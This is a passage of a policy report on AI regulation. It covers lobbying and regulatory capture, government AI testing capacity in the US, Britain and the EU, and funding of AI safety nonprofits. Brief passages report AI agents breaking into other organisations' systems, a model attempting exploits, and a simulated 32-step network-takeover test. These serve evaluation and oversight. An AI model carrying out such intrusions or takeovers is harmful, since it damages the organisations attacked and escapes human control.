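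The company in the earlier example wanted the government to underrate the danger, but a developer can also have a reason to exaggerate its model's abilities. It wants to impress customers and investors, and customers will pay more for a model that seems able to reason. Regulators also hear public boasts and may worry, which probably restrains some exaggeration. But a company can still boast about a model's skill at science while saying little about whether its safeguards work.

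### How lobbyists can sway policy without saying anything false

Much lobbying consists of doing work for legislators. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, modelled lobbying as a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour that lobbyists give to legislators who already share their aims. They thought that vote buying and persuasion did not explain professional lobbyists' behaviour well.

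Suppose a senator cares equally about protecting children from AI chatbots and about keeping American developers ahead of foreign ones. A bill on either would take 200 hours of staff work, and her office has only 200 hours to spare. A trade association then offers research, draft text and vote counts for the competitiveness bill, which would save her staff 150 hours. That bill would now need only 50 hours, so she will probably do it first, even though nobody has bribed her, deceived her or changed her mind. Her staff will then have 150 hours left, which is not enough for the child-protection bill.

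Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the writer Matt Yglesias, who argues that when some interests can afford to give legislators much more help than others, legislators spend more time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support. The model also applies to nonprofits, because a foundation that pays for free policy research makes some legislators' projects easier to pursue than others.

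Lobbyists can also give an agency more information than it can handle. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, call this tactic "information overload", drawing on the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. For example, an industry might organise a flood of similar comments on a draft rule. American agencies generally have to invite comments on proposed rules and respond to them, so the flood leaves staff less time to examine what the rule would do.

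There is little evidence so far of industry flooding agencies with information about AI. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed raised it, pointing to the many industry comments on NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Broad disclosure laws could make flooding easier, though, because an agency that demands all of a company's test logs may get more than its staff could read in a year.

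Industry can gain influence because a subject is hard to understand. Capture means steering public decisions towards the interests of the regulated industry, including through the information it supplies. The political scientist Nolan McCarty connected capture to complexity in *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), which begins with the debate about banking after the financial crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while opponents of intervention wanted to leave the market mostly alone. Congress kept the industry's structure but gave regulators more capacity and power to watch it.

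That middle course depends on regulators understanding what they are watching. In *New Conceptions of Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss summarise McCarty's argument that regulators come to rely on the industry's expertise as a field gets more complex, and that this tilts their decisions towards what the industry wants.

McCarty later formalized the argument in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm prefers. If the agency and the firm want different things, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears that the agency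 will use that effort against it.

AI governance resembles McCarty's model in some ways. Officials learn much of what they know about safety testing from the companies' own policies and system cards, and companies may volunteer less to a government that threatens strict rules. The American testing centre is especially exposed because companies can withdraw from its agreements. But the agency in the model can learn only from industry. McCarty's conclusions would apply less strongly if a public laboratory could run its own tests or an independent evaluator had proper access.

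Simpler rules might also help. An essay in ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and regulation, recommends them because special interests have the most influence when regulators depend on them to explain a complicated issue. Officials can apply a training-compute threshold, for example, without understanding how a model works, although such thresholds become outdated quickly.

### What did 17 experts say about AI companies?

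Wei and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of influence AI companies use in the United States. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, mostly with people at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They also interviewed one current and one former congressional staffer and four experts from Europe. One interview was with a group, so they spoke to slightly more than 17 people. Nobody they approached worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models at the time.

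Interviewees in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss and in what terms. They said that companies warn of losing a race with China and steer conversations towards technical details where they know more than anyone else. Some interviewees also thought that the companies' voluntary commitments had become the starting point for regulation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may be good if the commitments are sensible.

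Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with legislators, came up in 13 interviews. Public records support the impression that industry dominates this advocacy. By one count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels that year, senior European Commission members held 77% of their registered meetings about AI with industry.

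Academic capture came up in 10 interviews. University researchers who study large models often need a company's computers, which can draw them towards questions useful to the company. Companies also fund people who already agree with them, which makes those people more prominent without changing what they believe. Any rich donor can do the same, including a charity.

Information management, in which companies choose what to release and what to withhold, came up in nine interviews. One example was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Another was companies showing policymakers selected cases of responsible AI use to suggest that regulation is unnecessary.

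Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, which fits the earlier example's assumption that the company wants looser rules than the government does. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors. But companies sometimes ask for rules, and the interviewees disagreed about why. Some thought certain companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want their existing practices made law so that their competitors have to meet the same standard. If a government cannot tell these motives apart, it does not know in which direction to correct the company's advice.

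The interviews are good evidence that these channels exist. Much lobbying happens in private, and people who have seen it can describe what no public record contains. They can also point to cases that others can check. For example, two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticized technology companies. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

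The counts are much weaker evidence of how common each channel is, and they do not measure how much any channel changes policy. The interviewer showed people a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the answers partly reflect what it listed. Wei and colleagues found their interviewees through lists, web searches and referrals, and heard no defence from the companies. Even with a random sample, nine of 17 interviews would be consistent with roughly 30% to 75% of such experts holding that view, so the difference between nine and ten is too small to be informative. The interviews also predate Donald Trump's second term, which changed the officials in charge and their attitude to regulation.

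RAND, a research nonprofit, used gifts from its supporters to pay for the study, which is one of the more detailed accounts of how industry influences AI policy.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy as of early 2024, though many worried about its influence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They say a critic should state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of that move. They doubt that scholars have fully met this standard even for the old American airline regulator, a classic example of capture.

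The White House's voluntary accord of 2026 shows how demanding the standard for proving capture is. AI companies may well prefer the accord to compulsory audits, but that preference alone does not prove capture. A critic would need to argue that the public interest required audits and give evidence that the companies' efforts were a substantial reason the administration chose something weaker.

Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, puts more of the burden of proof on the agency. He thinks we should presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies propose, though he agrees that it may have good reasons to adopt a policy that industry favours. This is a sensible rule for deciding which agencies to investigate. Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard is better for deciding what happened in a particular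 case, although its emphasis on intent leaves out some harm. An agency that relies on a company because it has no experts of its own can write a bad rule even if the company meant well.

Carpenter and Moss also warn against concluding that a captured agency should be closed. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation or an entirely new regime would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that most capture is weak. If they are right, the risk that AI companies will influence a regulator is a reason to design the regulator carefully, and a reason not to have one only in extreme cases.

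### Do expertise and reputation keep companies honest?

Defenders of the companies can fairly say that nobody else knows as much about frontier models. Wei and colleagues accept that industry has to take part in policymaking and that its expertise is often real. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. These witnesses gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company, and refusing to hear them would have kept out the useful information along with the rest.

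The cheap-talk example also gives an argument for self-regulation. Suppose the government lets the company write the rule and then enforces it. The company always chooses t − 0.1, so the government's error is always 0.1. This is better than the typical error of 0.18 when the government asks for advice and then decides for itself, because the company now uses everything it knows. But if the bias is above about 0.29, the government does better by ignoring the company and setting the rule at 0.5. An unbiased measurement with a typical error below 0.1 would also be better than self-regulation. A government that does not know how biased the company is cannot tell whether self-regulation is the better choice.

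The Regulatory Review's *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* argues for a controlled version of this in cybersecurity, in which legislatures can use private expertise for public ends. Under management-based regulation, the law sets a goal and requires each company to write and follow its own plan for reaching it. This suits a field in which technical details change faster than legislation, but it still requires someone in government who can judge whether a plan is good.

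Reputation should also discourage companies from misleading officials, since a company that deals with a government for years has something to lose if it gets caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and a company with a reputation to protect falls somewhere in between. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that as the cost of misreporting becomes small, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk. Reputation therefore protects the government only if a company would lose enough by misleading it.

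That cost depends on the chance of getting caught. If slanting a report would save a company $20 million and exposure would cost it $100 million, the company comes out ahead on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in five. A false claim about what a model can do is risky because customers will soon be using the model, and comparable downloadable models tend to follow within months. Outsiders may never learn how a company used a model internally or whether it had a near miss, so concern for its reputation gives it much less reason to be candid about either.

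Companies have disclosed things that made them look bad, as in the reports of the July 2026 break-ins and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public. In the two-message example, such an admission corresponds to "high", which narrows the right strictness to a range of 0.3, while "low" leaves a range of 0.7. Officials should therefore generally learn more from a company's warning than from its reassurance.

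Anthropic's decision about Mythos is particularly credible because withholding a model from most customers costs money. But the decision also advertised the model, because security teams want to buy the skill that made it dangerous. The disclosures of the break-ins are harder to interpret because the victims were outside the companies and could have gone public themselves. These disclosures show that companies sometimes report bad news, but not what share of it they report, because outsiders do not know how much there was.

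## How much technical expertise do governments have?

Governments can check what AI companies tell them only if they employ people who can test models, and most employ few. Even the United States, home to most of the leading companies, spends about an eighth as much on its testing centre as Britain does. Three decades ago, Congress closed the office that advised it on technology.

### What Congress lost in 1995

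Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to tell its members what new technologies could do and what effects they might have. When a committee asked for a study, OTA's staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, gathered evidence and wrote a report that set out the options without choosing between them. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 reports, on subjects including acid rain, lie detectors and missile defence.

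Republicans won control of Congress after promising to cut its running costs, and they ended OTA's funding in 1995, their first year in charge. Critics complained that OTA's reports often arrived too late to affect a vote and that other agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also thought it favoured Democrats, partly because of its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, or more than $40 million in today's money. That is about four times what Congress now gives CAISI, although OTA covered every technology and AI would have been a small part of its work. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

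The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since taken over part of OTA's work. It began writing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service also answers members' questions. Both can explain published research on AI, but neither is responsible for testing unreleased models, so they can rarely tell members whether a company's account of its newest model is right.

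In November 2026, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. The caucus could respond much faster than the Office of Technology Assessment did. But after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the contacts who know most would probably work for the company that caused it.

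### What CAISSI does

The executive branch has its own testers at CAISI. IFP summarises the centre's tasks as bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring AI progress by running those tests, and sharing the results with agencies, industry and international standards bodies. Most of these tasks come from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends them but does not legally require them.

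Testing takes a lot of skilled labour. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, so testers have to try many setups to find the best it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model passed by trying every possible answer or failed because the question was faulty.

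According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, specialists from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and its agreements with companies allow testing on classified systems. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that total doesn't measure how thorough they were, since a quick check and a month of attempted hacking could each count as one.

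CAISI can test some models without asking their developers because anyone can download them. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In a letter to the White House, Republican Senator Budd praised the centre for finding significant security vulnerabilities and warning American businesses about them (Budd, 2026).

### How many people does $10 million buy?

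Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and the same amount in each of the two years before. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* gives the 2026 figure as "up to $10,000,000", so it was a maximum. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. The loan was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 and brought the 2026 budget to about $15 million.

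The loan made the centre look better funded than it was. Since February 2024 the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has favoured full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $27 million, including $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. It wrote the request before Anthropic announced Mythos. House appropriators proposed cutting NIST, the centre's parent agency, by $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). That cut would make it harder for NIST to support the centre from its other funds.

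In mid-November the government was still running on a stopgap funding law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws usually hold agencies at the previous year's level, so after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, the centre was probably back to about $10 million a year, without the loan.

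IFP's cost estimate gives an idea of how many people that pays for. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to include the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000 per employee. IFP then adds 10% for further overheads, and 18% of the new total for contracts (10%) and computing (8%). The centre therefore needs about $454,000 per employee ($350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18).

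| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill to write the centre into law | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" centre | 57 |
| $27 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" centre | 185 |
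| $100 million | Representative Obernolte's estimate | 220 |

The last column shows how many staff each budget could pay for using IFP's cost figures, and the centre's real headcount may differ. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, so about 19 or 20 of the 22 would be technical. They would have to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, Chinese models and standards. In IFP's full version, the $24.6 million for developing tests and standards would alone pay for about 70 people.

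The limited centre could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. It could do little to help intelligence agencies decide what to look for abroad, and it could not write responses to AI incidents into industry standards. The full centre would do all three, and it would test more models more often.

IFP wants a larger centre, and it based its estimate partly on conversations with AI evaluation organisations, which might win some of the contracts. But at least one of its assumptions, that tests will last for many years before they need major updates, makes the estimate too low. Anthropic's hacking tests suggest a much shorter life, since Claude Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded on tasks that Mythos completed consistently. A test that is far too hard for one model can be too easy for a model released a few months later, so the centre would have to keep paying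 people to write new ones.

IFP's comparison with Britain is less convincing. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it matched the UK's share of government spending, but AP's figures imply about $320 million. AP puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for the British institute, and the US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government. Even $320 million is far more than Congress has considered.

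Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a figure close to IFP's. He sponsored a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on 25 June. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat also wanted more than $20 million. Obernolte's figure does little to confirm IFP's, because he too advocates for the centre. But the administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told him in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources,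 OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The bill will also lapse in early January 2027, when a new Congress begins, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Obernolte had also been working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader package that would put the centre into law. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November Trahan was reworking their FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him.

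### Who runs CAISSI, and who sees its results?

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The White House reportedly pushed out the first, Collin Burns, in April because of his ties to Anthropic. However, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his departure on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

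The centre also said much less in public. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. This came a week after an executive order assigned classified testing of AI's hacking ability to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible, because its results help other researchers and the AI companies.

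CAISI still published some work at first. In July, it and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits and carry out attacks. Khanna, a Democratic congressman, cited the assessment in an August letter (Khanna, 2026). He also criticised the centre for leaving propaganda and censorship out of its latest reports on Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan required it to study both. By November, AP said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

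Governments have good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers. But officials can publish the conclusion without the method, as they did in the Kimi K3 assessment. If the centre publishes nothing, most members of Congress, state governments and foreign allies have to rely on the companies' system cards.

The White House also took more direct control. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men, according to CNA. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told AP that the White House had asked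 the centre's staff to report to it informally. Cairncross lost his job on 19 November, according to IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector*.

Supporters of the move told AP that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. That is plausible, because the confusion over which agencies could use Mythos came partly from a lack of direction at the top. Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. AP gives no example of this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the centre is not publishing. A NIST scientist who finds that a model is dangerous is also further removed from the president's industrial policy than an adviser who works alongside the people who make it.

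OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The cheap-talk model implies that a company can gain from a credible examiner. A company may also prefer a federal centre that needs its permission over a regulator that doesn't.

### Why is it hard for governments to hire AI experts?

The first obstacle is pay. IFP's estimate uses the highest salary the ordinary federal scale allows, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often in stock. NIST can use special authorities to exceed the cap for senior scientists, but each such hire uses up more of a small budget. Obernolte's bill would also limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could employ. He proposed an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that as well. Kratsios wants the centre to recruit talented people for short "tours of duty", so that they would give up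 a high salary for only a year or two.

Hiring is also slow. Federal agencies have taken about 100 days on average to fill a job in recent years, and a top-secret clearance can add many months. An expert who applies in January might start work in April and get a clearance in October. Mozilla estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple before the expert could join a classified test. Someone on a two-year tour would have spent a quarter of it waiting for the clearance.

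Agencies have also lost staff. CISA, which waited until June for full access to Mythos Preview, has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to Reuters figures in Entrevue's *United States* (2026). A powerful model is less useful to an agency with fewer people to run it and fix the flaws it finds. CAISI has also had departures.

Political turnover also makes recruiting harder. The centre has had three names since 2023, and each change of leadership gives companies another set of people to deal with. The treatment of Burns may do more lasting damage. Nearly everyone with experience of training frontier models has worked for one of a few companies. If recruits can lose the post because of a past job at one of them, the government rules out some of the few people who could do the work, and others will hesitate to leave a well-paid job. It is also reasonable to worry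 that former employees may keep friends or stock at a company they now have to examine. Rules that make them sell the stock and stay out of decisions about their old employer would address much of this without excluding them.

In December 2025, the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for up to two years, with technology companies as partners. Most of them would be early in their careers. A programme like this can help agencies build software and use AI, but it is less likely to supply someone who can judge whether a company has tested its model properly, because few people have the experience for that so early in their careers.

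### How do Britain and the European Union compare?

The better-funded UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom came from AI companies and universities, and it builds its own tests. One is a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over fully. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, though not on every attempt.

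Such a test can reveal a danger that separate puzzles would miss. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing each step and has to start again if it fails. It would complete all 32 steps in 19% of attempts (0.95³²). If its success rate on each step rose to 99%, it would finish 72% of the time. An official who saw only the scores for single steps would see a small improvement, even though the chance of a complete takeover had nearly quadrupled. Real models can often retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how steady progress on small tasks can produce a sudden jump in success on a long one.

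The institute's staff can tell a good safety test from a bad one, and they can find dangers that a company missed in a model it submitted. But they still need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, because British law gives the institute no right to demand them.

The European Union has more legal power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office, which does this work, had about 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office also had to deal with the rest of the Act. The Commission therefore planned to spend about €9 million on outside contractors to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Act also lets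 it appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

A fine is a credible threat only if the AI Office can show that a company broke the rules, which for a frontier model may depend on a difficult technical judgement. The company will have its own researchers to dispute that judgement. An agency with both the AI Office's powers and Britain's testers would be in a much stronger position than either body is now.

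Smaller countries cannot expect to build an institute like Britain's, but the *International AI Safety Report* gives them some of the same expertise for free. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries and several international bodies nominated its advisory panel. The report reviews the research on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, and it notes where experts disagree, but it does not recommend policies.

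An official in a country with no AI institute can use the report to check whether a company's claim fits the wider evidence. But the report mostly reviews published work and does not include tests of unreleased models, so it lacks much of the information that companies do not disclose. A full edition takes about a year. The first appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

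### Could governments buy or borrow the expertise?

Governments could buy AI tests from contractors, just as they buy fighter jets. Contractors can pay staff more than the federal salary cap and hire within weeks. In the letter, Budd points to a healthy American market of research groups and benchmarking organisations that already work with the leading companies. Even IFP partly agrees. It assigns few staff to general capability tests because industry does these well, and it thinks outsiders could do much of the research on hidden backdoors in models.

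Government agencies can also lend each other staff, universities can send them researchers for a few years, and foundations pay for some technical fellows. Experts on nuclear and biological weapons already work at the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and IFP expects them to help CAISSI write tests in their fields. However, IFP considers staff loans between agencies and similar measures too piecemeal to sustain even its limited centre.

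Hiring outside testers gets around the pay cap but does not make a small budget go further. If they cost as much per person as government staff, $10 million pays for about 22 people, and probably fewer if the contractors charge market rates. The White House accord of September relies on companies to pay instead. Companies agreed to work with outside auditors, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluators. But a company that pays its auditor can limit what the auditor sees or hire a different one, which brings back much of the problem of depending on industry for information. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing has if the largest companies choose their own evaluators.

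A government that buys tests still has to decide which dangers to test for, whether the contractor's method was sound and what to do about the result. When something goes wrong, it has to be able to make these decisions within days. A few good people can supervise contractors on a well-defined question, such as whether a model can find flaws in a particular kind of software. They would struggle to supervise work on hacking, biology and several new models at once, which is roughly what the United States now asks of CAISI.

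## Who funds AI policy and safety nonprofits, and how much?

Few governments can afford many testers of their own, so nonprofits funded by donations do much of the outside checking of AI companies. In 2025 the main AI safety funders gave roughly $555 million for technical research and policy work. Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of it, mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

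| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna (Facebook) | 400 | 1,000 | Staff forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy clients whom it advises | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake of about 26% in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Guess at AI safety's share of a $1 billion pledge |
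| Macroscopic Ventures | Founders' gifts and investments, including an early one in Anthropic | 30 | 100 | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly Jaan Tallinn (Skype) | 35 | 30 | Middle of its planned range |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Five smaller funds | Many donors, including some of those above | 20 | 40 | Mixed |

Many of these figures are guesses based on public statements, and some money is counted twice because the large funders also give to the small ones. The 2025 total is at least plausible, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety.

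The largest number in the table is hard to reconcile with other reported figures. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. But Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion to all causes that year, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. About half of that was for health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Together, the AI and health grants would leave nothing for animal welfare, housing or medical research, which Coefficient also funds.

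The total may be higher than $2 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith in late August that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in the previous year. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). If the total stays near $2 billion, AI grants will probably be well below the forecast but still far above the 2025 level.

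Longview's figure is less certain. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and doubling that increase to estimate the full year gives about $350 million. But one client's large gift in the spring could account for much of the increase.

The published totals do not separate policy from technical work clearly enough to calculate a total for either. Coefficient does classify individual grants in its records, where it lists $36.6 million for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, as technical safety. That grant is equivalent to 9% of everything Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, so the split between policy and technical funding could vary considerably from year to year. The two categories also overlap, since Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which senators then took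 up.

### Donors with other priorities

Most of the funders in the table worry mainly about catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, focuses instead on AI's effects on jobs, democracy, education, culture and security. In October 2025 it announced that it would spend $500 million on this work over five years. That would average $100 million a year, about as much as Macroscopic plans to spend in 2026. The coalition's members include the MacArthur, Ford and Mellon foundations, whose money comes from older industries such as insurance, cars and banking. Another member is the Omidyar Network, which the founder of eBay set up.

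The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, owes much of its size to one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens of another cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million. That is more than all the funders in the table gave in 2025. The institute can spend from its own reserves for years, so it depends unusually little on other donors.

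A government that hears only from groups funded by the first set of donors may learn a lot about biological weapons and little about automated hiring. Humanity AI's funding makes that less likely, although it is still small compared with Coefficient's.

### How do funders choose what to support?

Average grant size varies widely among funders. Coefficient's public records list 226 AI grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended an average of roughly $390,000 for each of 89 organisations. Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund projects, made 234 grants averaging $26,000.

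Coefficient increasingly decides for itself what the field lacks and then looks for someone to build it. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of its AI governance and policy team advertised for recruiters to headhunt founders for new organisations. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to free up that time. An organisation that everyone agrees is missing may appear sooner this way, but only if Coefficient's staff notice the gap, and they are more likely to approach people they have heard of.

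Funders can use open calls to reach people they don't already know. Coefficient ran one for AI governance until January 2026, and people anywhere in the world could submit a short expression of interest. However, the funder still sets the topic, and a call attracts only people who already have a project in mind.

Longview mostly advises donors. Its staff investigate nonprofits and recommend grants, and the donor decides whether to make them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* names the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as offering similar services. An adviser can influence where hundreds of millions of dollars go without owning the money, and someone who looks up the donor may never see the adviser's name.

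In regranting, a donor gives several people a budget each and lets them decide what to fund. Manifund's regrantors can get money to a researcher within days. They have less time to check each grant, but a mistake usually costs tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"):

1. Nonprofits apply and describe what they would do with the money.
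2. The fund appoints a panel of recommenders, who read the applications and discuss them.
3. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the first dollars would do and how fast the benefit of further dollars falls.
4. Each funder, such as Tallinn, says how much money it would trust each recommender to direct.
5. A computer program simulates the recommenders taking turns to give away small sums. Each sum goes wherever that recommender's curves put the highest value on the next dollar, given what the applicants have already received.
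6. The recommenders look at the results, argue and revise their curves. The funders then make final adjustments and pay.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, take turns giving $100,000 until each has given $200,000. Ana scores the first $100,000 for a testing laboratory at 10 and the second at 6. She scores the first $100,000 for a think tank at 7, and sees no value in funding a campaign group. Ben scores the first $100,000 for the campaign group at 8 and the second at 4. He scores the laboratory at 5 and then 3, and the think tank at 2. Ana goes first and picks the laboratory, and Ben picks the campaign group. Ana then picks the think tank, because she scores it at 7 and the laboratory's second $100,000 at 6. Ana has already funded the laboratory's first $100,000, so Ben would score another grant to it at 3. He gives the campaign group its second $100,000 instead, which he scores at 4.

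The campaign group gets half the money even though Ana thinks it is worthless. A committee that needed both votes would have given it nothing. The fund wants this result because it believes a project that one well-informed person loves is often better to fund than one that nobody minds. But a recommender who thinks a grant would do harm has to talk the others out of it or persuade the funders to step in. Although the panel spreads the judgement among several people, most of the money is still Tallinn's, so he could end the arrangement.

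Funders may be shorter of staff than of money. By one count from mid-2026, Coefficient had about 70 people working on AI safety grants, or one for every $14 million it expected to give. The OpenAI Foundation had two, or one for every $125 million. A foundation with so few staff for its spending has to either hire more people or make very large grants to existing organisations.

### What happens when a large donor leaves?

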